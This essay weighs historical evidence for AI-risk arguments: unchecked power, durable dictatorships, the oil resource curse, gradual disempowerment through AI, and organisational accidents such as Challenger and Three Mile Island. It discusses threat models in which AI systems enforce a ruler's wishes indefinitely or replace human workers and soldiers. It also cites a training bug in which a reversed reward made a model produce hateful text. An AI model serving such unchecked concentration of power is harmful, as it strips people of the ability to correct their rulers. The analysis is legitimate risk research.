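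The volunteers for the Stanford prison experiment may also have been unusual. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007) placed two versions of a newspaper advertisement, one for "a psychological study of prison life" and one that left out "of prison life". The people who answered the prison version scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy. People cited the experiment for decades as proof that power corrupts, but its results may partly reflect the kind of people who volunteer for a prison study.

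Diplomats in New York provide a more realistic test, although the harm was trivial. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that Kuwait's diplomats each left about 250 violations a year unpaid, while Sweden's and Norway's left none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more violations. Conscience therefore restrained some diplomats when nothing else did. But after the city gained the power in late 2002 to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, unpaid violations fell by almost 98%.

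### Could a dictatorship last forever?

A dictatorship that ends after thirty years can do terrible harm without being an existential catastrophe. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. Most had ended by 2010, through coups, lost elections, uprisings, rebellions and invasions, but more than half of the breakdowns led to another dictatorship. In earlier work, Geddes found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personalist regimes 15 and single-party regimes 23.

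If the yearly risk of ending is constant, as in the earlier estimate for great-power wars, a regime with an average lifespan of 23 years has about a 1% chance of lasting a century. States last longer than the regimes that govern them. Using a database of more than 300 states over five millennia, Kemp gives an average lifespan of 326 years, but only 155 years for empires larger than a million square kilometres. An average of 326 years implies a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting ten thousand. States don't seem to become safer with age. Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues found in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) that the yearly risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off.

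A regime would need a yearly risk of failure of about one in 14,000 to have an even chance of lasting ten thousand years. That is roughly 600 times lower than the risk for single-party regimes, and nothing in history suggests it is possible. People who expect AI to make it possible have to argue that AI would remove the usual causes of failure.

80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing if machines did all the work and fighting, and that a government ruling the entire world would have no foreign enemies. It also argues that AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death.

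A dictator's death rarely brings down the regime. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) covers 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and in 92% of cases the regime survived. But policy often changes. Within three years of Stalin's death, his successors had released a large part of the prison-camp population and denounced him. Within a few years of Mao's, the Communist Party had begun to dismantle collective farming. Such recoveries have probably saved more lives than the fall of regimes has, and AI that preserved a dead ruler's wishes would prevent them.

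Foreign countries can also be an obstacle to dictatorship. *The Totalitarian Threat* (Caplan 2008) argues that richer and freer neighbours undermined communist rule because citizens and officials could see that their own country was falling behind. No one could make that comparison under a world government. History shows which obstacles a permanent dictatorship would have to overcome. It doesn't show whether AI can overcome them, because there has never been a world government or an army of AI soldiers who never refuse an order.

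Kemp expects domination to end in collapse rather than last forever, and he thinks many past collapses helped ordinary people. His clearest modern case is Somalia, where Siad Barre's dictatorship fell in 1991. A decade later, 30% fewer women were dying in childbirth, infant mortality was down 24%, and most measures had improved even relative to neighbouring countries. But this comparison leaves out the famine that killed more than 200,000 Somalis in 1991–92, just after the state collapsed. Another famine killed about 250,000 in 2010–12. Kemp himself thinks a modern collapse would be much worse than the ancient ones because most people can no longer return to farming and there are about 10,000 nuclear weapons.

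Kemp's wider claim that rising inequality precedes collapse is hard to assess without knowing how many societies became more unequal and survived. As he says, this is difficult to learn from the archaeological record, because palaces and inscriptions contain far more evidence about the rich than about the people who fed them.

### The dangers of dispersing power

Spreading power more widely could also be dangerous. If one group controlled all advanced AI, it would have no competitor to race against, and terrorists could not use the technology to make a biological weapon. Bales expects that future AI systems could help more states and terrorist groups acquire such weapons, and that each additional laboratory would be another place a disease could leak from.

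If each group with access to a weapon has an independent 0.1% chance of using it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of nine groups uses it is just under 1%. With a thousand groups, the chance is 63%. Even if 999 of the thousand were completely peaceful, the risk would depend on the last one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and chemists, and intended to kill on a large scale when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. The death toll was limited to 13 largely because the sarin was impure and the cult had no good way to spread it.

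This is a good argument against giving everybody access to dangerous technology, but a much weaker one for having rulers whom nobody can remove. A democracy can forbid private citizens to keep smallpox, and its voters can still remove the government. Unchecked governments have not been careful with biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. 80,000 Hours adds that a struggle for sole control of AI could make the race more reckless while it lasted. It does not claim to know whether concentrated power would raise or lower the other risks from AI on balance.

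The claim that unchecked power causes harm passes the first of the four tests, though the evidence is weaker for mass murder than for bad policy. Studies of leaders' sudden deaths show that individual autocrats affect their countries more than democratic leaders do, and the Chinese famine shows in detail how millions can die when nobody dares to correct a ruler. No natural experiment of comparable quality links dictatorship to genocide. On the second test, most of the studies agree that checks protect a government's own citizens, and the effect is large. Checks protect foreigners and colonial subjects much less, so the risk depends both on whether a government has checks on its power and on whether the people it might harm can use them.

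## Do rulers who need their people less treat them worse?

Even people who cannot vote can resist a bad government by hiding their income, going on strike or refusing to fight. A government that needs their taxes, work and military service therefore has a reason to keep them fairly content. It might lose that reason if machines could do the work and the fighting.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could give governments less reason to treat their people well. A government needs money, workers and soldiers, and the people who supply them can threaten to stop. To prevent this, it gives them schools, courts and eventually votes. But if AI systems did most of the work, the government could tax the companies that owned them. If AI also ran the police and the army, the government would no longer need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. People could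 still strike or protest, but this would do the government little harm, so it would have less reason to keep giving them schools and votes.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that an obvious remedy, having the government tax AI companies and share the money, could make citizens even weaker, because they would all depend on the government for their living costs without having any power over it.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) put more weight on investment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of school costs the government $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000, of which it takes 30% in tax. It gets back $15,000, so even a selfish government would pay for the school. If AI reduced the gain in earnings to $20,000, the government would get back only $6,000 and lose money on every pupil. Drago and Laine think powerful people and companies would stay in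 charge, at least for a while, and would stop investing in everybody else. Kulveit and colleagues think powerful people and companies could lose control too, as officials and managers hand over more and more decisions to AI systems without anyone planning it.

One step in this argument, that people are treated better when they are needed, is doubtful even without AI. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people and used violence to keep them working. Leopold's agents took hostages in the Congo because they needed people to collect rubber. After the Black Death made workers scarce in the fourteenth century, serfdom declined in England, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe tied peasants to the land. Being needed helps people who can refuse or leave, but it can lead to coercion of people who can't.

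### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of whether rulers who need their people less treat them worse. A government that sells oil gets its money from an industry that employs few people, so it can manage with low taxes or none. Political scientists call a government that relies on such income a rentier state. One version of the resource curse is the claim that this income makes the government less accountable.

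*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) tested whether relying on oil exports makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and adjusted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership in a group of rich industrial countries, and the democracy score five years earlier. Countries that relied more on oil exports became less democratic. For a country as reliant as Nigeria or Kuwait, the estimated loss was 1.5 points. The effect was smaller in rich countries. If a country of 20 million people found a field that produced $10 billion of oil a year, its estimated loss would be 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

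Exports of other minerals had a similar effect to oil, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the argument about dependence, because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to private owners. But oil also makes a government richer, and a rich government can buy supporters and pay for more police. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes had ever led people in the Middle East to demand democracy. If Waterbury is right, oil may help dictators mainly by giving them money to spend.

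A bigger problem is that countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways. Researchers often deal with this by comparing each country with itself over time, so that permanent differences such as geography cancel out. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their oil income grew, as would be expected if oil harms democracy. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, they found this pattern in only eight. Democracy and resource income rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their main statistical test, on 163 countries, also showed no sign that resource income harmed democracy.

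In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reached a different conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that most oil states had become more democratic because most of the world had, so the question is whether they did so as fast as other countries. The table gives the chance that a country would become a democracy in a given year. In the table, oil producers are countries with at least $100 of oil and gas income per person.

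| Period | Countries with little or no oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship without oil had a 56% chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years, compared with 29% for one with oil. The yearly rate of becoming a democracy was 0.74% among countries with more than $500 of oil income per person and 3.51% among all the others.

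Andersen and Ross explain the change by who received the oil money. Until the 1960s, a few Western companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' property or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Haber and Menaldo's data therefore mostly covered years when governments had little oil money to spend. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove this explanation, because the records of when each government took control are too poor.

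The rate at which oil-producing dictatorships fell hardly changed between the two periods, while other dictatorships began to fall about twice as often. This could be because oil money protected the producers, or because of differences between regions. Many of the dictatorships that fell were in Latin America and eastern Europe, where the end of the Cold War mattered a great deal. Many of those with oil were in the Middle East, where few countries became democratic, with or without oil. Andersen and Ross adjusted for democracy in neighbouring countries, which helps but can't remove every difference between regions.

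Their estimates also depend on when oil's effect is assumed to begin. If it begins after 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it begins after 1984, the loss is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think both figures understate the effect, because each averages dictatorships, where oil has an effect, with democracies, where other studies found no average effect.

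### Better comparisons, and continued disagreement

Kristopher Ramsay used something closer to a natural experiment in *Revisiting the Resource Curse* (2011). When a natural disaster disrupts oil production in one part of the world, the price rises, and oil-producing countries elsewhere earn more for reasons unrelated to their own politics. Ramsay found that the extra income made these countries less democratic.

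*Oil discoveries and democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) estimated how democratic each country would have been without its largest oil discoveries. On average, the countries ended up 8% less democratic than that estimate. The effect depended on a country's existing institutions, and it did not appear in countries that were already fairly democratic.

Other researchers doubt that there is a political resource curse. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find large differences between regions and substantial evidence against the curse. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2021), they argue that the data leave out countries that never came to exist. Kuwait and Qatar may owe their independence partly to oil, while larger neighbours absorbed similar small monarchies that had none. A study of independent countries therefore includes the oil monarchies that survived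 but leaves out many poor ones that might have lasted just as long. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner found that oil no longer helped dictatorships survive.

Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, called the evidence that oil makes dictatorships last longer "robust". Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, say researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade or more earlier. Ramsay's result is a good reason to think oil has some effect, but after two decades of work its size is still uncertain.

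### Norway and the Gulf

Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who warns other countries against expecting the same result. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press, long before it found oil. Voters could therefore remove any politician who tried to take the money.

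Norway is also a mild case, since its government still needs its citizens' work and gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Oil has supplied about 75% of the Saudi government's revenue. An earlier democracy may not be enough to protect people, as in Venezuela, which was a democracy for four decades while depending on oil revenue. In late 2002, workers at the national oil company went on strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. He dismissed about 18,000 of them, restored production and stayed in power, and his government and its successor then dismantled much of the democracy.

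Rulers in the Gulf once relied on local merchants for money. Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchants after the discovery of oil. Kuwait kept some of its older habit of holding rulers to account. Its merchants had pushed their ruler into accepting an elected council in 1938, eight years before the country exported any oil, and Kuwait later had the most assertive parliament in the Gulf, until its emir suspended it in 2024.

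Gulf citizens often lived well despite losing influence. In *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each then had a single ruler for decades, and both received a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman did better because its sultan faced a serious rebellion and needed to win people over, while Equatorial Guinea's president faced no such threat.

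Drago and Laine accept that the threat of revolt can produce a welfare state, but they don't think it would save people from AI. A ruler can withdraw the benefits once the threat has passed, and surveillance and armed drones might make any revolt hopeless.

Foreigners make up about nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they do most of the work. Neither country could function without them, and both need their citizens' work much less. Yet foreigners have far fewer rights than citizens, because the government can deport a foreign worker who complains and easily hire another.

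### Soldiers, revolts and the vote

If dependence gives people power, governments should have made concessions when they needed large armies. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage looked for such concessions in taxes on the rich. The top rate of income tax in the United States rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), they found that rates rose much more in countries that fought in the First World War with mass armies than in countries that stayed out. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), they tracked inheritance taxes in 19 countries over nearly two centuries. Taxes on large inheritances were much higher after mass mobilisation, but giving more people the vote made little difference.

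Wars are expensive, and a government short of money may tax the rich because they have money. Most of the evidence also comes from the two world wars, so there are only a few independent cases. Scheve and Stasavage themselves argue that when the state forces poor men to risk their lives, people feel that fairness requires the rich to give up some of their wealth. This explanation differs a little from bargaining, because it depends on voters and politicians being convinced by an argument rather than on soldiers threatening to stop fighting.

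In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested whether the threat of revolt leads governments to extend the vote. They measured the threat by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which can frighten a government that didn't cause them. Unrest at home would be a less reliable measure, because a government may provoke it by refusing reform. Between 1820 and 1938, European governments extended the vote after such events abroad. War also had some effect, but economic development had little.

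A revolution abroad can also spread ideas, so reformers may win because more people agree with them. And fear doesn't always lead to lasting reform. Prussia's king conceded a broad vote for men during the revolutions of 1848. A year later, with the danger over, his government weighted votes by how much tax each man paid. The few richest taxpayers, who supplied much of the government's money, then chose as many electors as the poor majority did.

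Military service has not reliably won people the vote either. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most Black Southerners could not vote until the 1960s. The Soviet Union had one of the largest conscript armies in history but did not hold free elections. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving as soldiers.

The evidence from when governments stopped needing mass armies is more encouraging. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote, so rights can outlast the dependence that helped to produce them. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose theory Aidt and Jensen were testing, argue that people in revolt demand votes rather than money because a government can cancel a payment once the crowd has gone home, but voters can punish it later. However, the British and American governments still needed their citizens'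 work and taxes, so they had lost only part of their reason to respect those rights. The top American income tax rate did fall, to 28% by 1988, although there were many other reasons for that.

### Three different claims

"Treating people worse" could mean that a government stops answering to them, that it harms them, or that it shuts them out of power forever. The evidence is strongest for the loss of accountability, mainly in dictatorships, where oil seems to help rulers resist demands for democracy. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about democracies, but the oil studies give much less reason to expect a working democracy to fail because its government has found another source of money.

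The evidence that such rulers actively harm their people is weaker. Equatorial Guinea's government badly neglected its people while Oman's looked after them, so not needing their citizens seems to give rulers more choice about how to treat them. Some research links oil income to more repression, but the worst mass deaths in the previous section, in the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia, happened under governments that relied heavily on their peasants' work and grain.

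None of these findings shows that a government can exclude its people permanently. Even at the 0.74% yearly rate for the largest oil producers, a dictatorship would have about a 50% chance of becoming a democracy within a century. In Iran, strikes by oil workers in late 1978 cut off much of the Shah's income, and he fled in January 1979. Every oil state has needed people to run its wells and guard its palaces. Kulveit and colleagues expect permanent exclusion because AI could replace these people too, and no country has been in that position. *The Intelligence Curse* does not depend on exclusion being permanent. According to a reply to readers in the LessWrong discussion of the series, its arguments for making AI safer work even if the risks are "merely catastrophic".

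The claim that rulers who need their people less become less accountable therefore partly passes the first of the four tests, because of Ramsay's study of oil prices and Aidt and Jensen's study of foreign revolutions. It does poorly on the second, because researchers still disagree about whether oil affects democracy at all. Estimates range from no effect to a cut of almost four-fifths in a dictatorship's yearly chance of becoming a democracy.

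## Why do organisations that know a danger still have disasters?

Competition and unchecked power can lead people to accept dangers that fall mostly on others. Disasters also happen in organisations where everybody wants to prevent them, and often somebody has already noticed the fault. In 1981, engineers found the first case of hot gas damaging a seal in a space shuttle booster rocket. A seal of the same kind failed in January 1986, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing all seven people on board.

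Hendrycks and colleagues use such cases to argue that AI companies could have catastrophic accidents even without competitors. They point out that the space race had largely ended by 1986, and that the Soviet state ran both the Chernobyl reactor and the laboratory at Sverdlovsk from which anthrax escaped. Their example from AI comes from OpenAI, where researchers tidying up code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a system. They wanted the system to write helpful text, but overnight it began to write hateful and sexually explicit text.

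*Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (Maas, 2018) goes further and argues that some AI accidents are inevitable, because many AI systems are hard to understand and act too fast for people to stop them. Maas makes an exception for systems whose advice people carry out slowly, such as those that advise on prison sentences, because someone has time to notice an error. His argument relies on a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

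### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

Perrow's theory is about systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, there is little slack between the parts, so a failure in one quickly affects others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if one department has a crisis, the others carry on. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called this a normal accident because it follows from the system's design, though such accidents may be rare.

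Operators of a complex system cannot practise for every combination of failures. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three.

The accident at Three Mile Island began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left the valves on those pumps' lines closed after maintenance, and a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown this. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open. A light in the control room made it seem that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument gave the impression that the reactor had too much water. Training had taught the operators to fear this, so they reduced the emergency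 cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped.

None of the failures at Three Mile Island would have been serious alone. After the accident, the industry retrained its operators and improved its equipment. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow called these steps useful but minor. He later argued that society should abandon nuclear power.

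*Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) argues that bad management explains the accident better than normal accident theory does. Good evidence supports this. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also reduced the emergency cooling. They escaped serious damage because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors then foresaw such an accident and warned colleagues that operators needed new instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

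Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, also complains that the theory covers very few accidents and that its main terms are too vague to show which ones. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow himself blamed Challenger, Chernobyl and the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal in India on serious failures of management, and did not think the technology had made them inevitable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Perrow to show that accidents are inevitable, but their main examples include two that he thought better managers could have prevented.

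In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one way to make a system safer, adding backups. They agree that backups can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a dangerous material, simplify a design or build in more slack. They can even limit the damage without predicting the cause, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks.

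### Organisations with very few accidents

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying how some organisations do hazardous work for years with hardly any serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their examples included American aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

On one aircraft carrier, a sailor realised that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. He reported it. Officers sent airborne aircraft to land ashore until somebody found the tool, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend him. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an overview of the research, lists the habits behind this kind of response. Leaders make safety a priority, the people closest to a danger can act on it, several people check the same thing, and everyone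 learns from near misses. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that people who use AI for high-risk work need to form this kind of organisation together with their software.

It is hard to tell whether these habits prevented accidents. Bourrier (2011) explains that the researchers decided at the start which organisations were highly reliable. They did not compare these organisations with similar ones that had many accidents, which might have had the same habits.

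Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation would pass this test. If a catastrophe is possible every second, an organisation that has one every day still avoids it 86,399 times out of 86,400. They add that landings on aircraft carriers have a high accident rate compared with many other high-risk activities.

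They also deny that these organisations disprove Perrow's theory. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. This makes the system loosely coupled, as Perrow would recommend. The researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when officers could postpone flights in bad weather. They also described staff who knew almost everything technical about their work. Their findings may therefore be less useful to an organisation that is in a hurry or works with a technology it doesn't understand.

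### A test on nuclear weapons

In *The limits of safety* (1993), Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear forces. They should have been a good case for the optimists, because they had plenty of money, strict discipline and an obvious reason to avoid an accidental war. No such war had happened, and Sagan searched military records to find out whether good organisation was the reason.

He found a series of dangerous failures. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and raised the alarm, which also alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered pilots to take off. The pilots of nuclear-armed fighters thought war had begun and headed for the runway. An officer stopped them by driving towards them and flashing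 his headlights.

In another case, a backup meant to help commanders recognise a false alarm could have caused one. The US Air Force worried that a Soviet attack might begin with a strike on the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so it kept a bomber carrying nuclear weapons flying nearby to check that the base was still there. In January 1968, the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, and might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

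Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. In *Limits of safety*, a conference paper, he gives three reasons why nuclear organisations can't be completely safe. Backups can share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly, and people who want to protect themselves or their units make it harder to learn from mistakes.

A defender of high-reliability theory can answer that none of the incidents led to a nuclear explosion, perhaps because well-trained people stopped them. Sagan was also looking for failures, and military records contain much less about the occasions when a safeguard worked. His cases are good evidence that discipline and backups didn't make nuclear forces as safe as people believed but, like other nuclear near misses, they can't show how close the world came to war.

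The theories are difficult to refute in their strongest forms. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a long record without a normal accident doesn't show that one will never happen. If a high-reliability organisation has a disaster, its admirers can say that it must have stopped being highly reliable. Weaker claims are easier to test. Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and Testing Normal Accident Theory in Petrochemical Plants and Refineries* (2001) found that more complex refineries released hazardous substances more often. This supports Perrow's idea that complexity is dangerous, but complex refineries also have more pipes and valves that can leak, and the finding doesn't show that any particular accident was unavoidable.

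### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examines why NASA launched Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they studied it and decided that enough of the ring remained to fly safely. More damage followed on later flights, but the shuttle always came back. The engineers gradually came to see the damage as something to expect and monitor, rather than as a sign that the design was wrong.

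Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the departure seems normal. She found that the managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the launch was safe, though she had expected them to have knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The forecast was for freezing weather. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. NASA had once required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but this time they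 had to show that it was unsafe.

Two errors in reasoning made this harder. The first was to treat earlier successes as proof of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes would still be about 38%:

chance of 24 safe flights = 0.96^24 ≈ 0.38

The shuttle could therefore have had this record and still been very dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight as low as one in 100,000, while working engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before it retired the fleet in 2011.

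The second error was to look mainly at the flights with damaged rings. Some of these had launched in cold weather and some in warm, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The pattern was clear once the flights without damage were included, because the rings were damaged on all four launches below 65°F (18°C) but on only three of the 19 warmer launches for which NASA had recovered the boosters. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about one in 250.

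Studying only disasters is the same mistake as studying only damaged rings. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle programme had over 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing flights to continue despite a problem that had not been fully solved. The shuttle had a little over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it. Investigators would therefore have had a good chance of finding a waiver connected to almost any accident, even if waivers were unrelated to danger.

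Challenger is good evidence that competent people can follow their organisation's procedures and cause a catastrophe, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Barkett and colleagues accept that their own cases, which also include Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, have this limit. They cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, including healthcare and rail. But if the process is that common, most organisations that go through it must avoid disaster, at least for a long time.

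The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 made Vaughan's explanation more convincing, because she had described the same process seven years earlier. Pieces of insulating foam had struck shuttles during many earlier launches, and managers had come to see this as a maintenance problem. Then one piece made a hole in Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing another seven people.

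Both accidents happened under outside pressure, although Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that Challenger shows what happens without it. NASA no longer had to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, but Dulac and colleagues say it had to keep launching shuttles to justify its budget. Poor organisation and outside pressure may often be parts of the same cause.

### Does a good safety climate prevent injuries?

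Injuries at work are common enough for researchers to compare safe and unsafe organisations. Researchers often measure safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much their organisation really cares about safety. In a questionnaire, they might ask employees whether managers would stop work to deal with a danger.

Michael Christian and colleagues combined the results of many such studies in *Workplace Safety* (2009). Groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries, and this link was stronger than for any personal quality they examined, such as workers' knowledge of safety. Jeremy Beus and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), especially for questions about managers' commitment to safety.

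The links are modest. The average correlations in the two reviews mostly lie between about −0.1 and −0.4, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect one. At a correlation of −0.25, a workplace with a worse-than-average climate has about a 58% chance of having more injuries than average, compared with 42% for one with a better-than-average climate, assuming that climate and injuries both follow bell curves.

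A poor safety climate might cause injuries, but injuries could also make employees think that their managers don't care about safety. Beus and colleagues compared studies of injuries that happened before the climate survey with studies of injuries that happened after it. Climate was more strongly linked to the earlier injuries. Some of the correlation is therefore probably due to injuries changing employees' opinions, although climate also predicted later injuries to some extent.

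Under-reporting creates a different bias. Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared official injury records with medical records at 38 construction contractors. Contractors with a poor safety climate failed to report about 80% of the injuries they should have reported, while those with a good climate failed to report just under half. If two contractors each had 100 such injuries, the one with the poor climate might report 20 and the other more than 50, so the one with the poor climate would look safer. Studies that use official records may therefore underestimate the benefit of a good climate.

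Dov Zohar came closer to testing cause and effect in *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002). He interviewed workers about how often their supervisors talked to them about safety, and gave some of the supervisors weekly feedback on the answers. These supervisors began to discuss safety more often, and in their groups minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs. Supervisors in the comparison groups discussed safety about as often as before. The study was small, but it shows that managers can improve safety by changing what they pay attention to.

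Fewer minor injuries do not necessarily mean a lower risk of disaster. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid. The studies of nuclear reactors have the same weakness.

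### Laboratory infections and escapes

People who work with dangerous microbes know what they are trying to contain, and they still have accidents. *Laboratory-Acquired Infections and Pathogen Escapes Worldwide Between 2000 and 2021* (2024), by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues, draws on journals and news reports and records 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes from laboratories. About half of the infections were with one type of salmonella, which usually causes food poisoning. The escapes involved more dangerous microbes, including the SARS virus, anthrax and polio.

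These are minimum figures, because most countries don't require laboratories to publish their accidents. The United States makes laboratories report any possible release of certain dangerous microbes and toxins to the government. Between 2004 and 2010, it received more than 600 reports of incidents, which led to 11 known infections and no deaths. A "release" could be a spill that exposed one worker inside the laboratory, so the reports don't mean that microbes reached the public hundreds of times. But they show that many more incidents become known when reporting is compulsory. Most of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues found were in North America, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than differences in how careful laboratories are.

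In one of the 16 escapes, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old drains at a research site in Pirbright, England, in 2007 and infected cattle on nearby farms. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work, but the organisations that shared the site had not agreed who should pay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues that dividing responsibility for AI among developers, operators and regulators can provide useful checks if everybody knows who can intervene, but can also leave a danger that nobody deals with.

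Most laboratory accidents harm few people, so the average harm is a poor guide to the worst that could happen. In 1977, a strain of influenza that had disappeared two decades earlier returned and spread around the world. It was so similar to the old strain that scientists think people must have reintroduced it, through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Some scientists think that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, but this is disputed. If either pandemic started with a laboratory accident, it probably killed more people than all other known laboratory accidents combined.

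### How flying became safer

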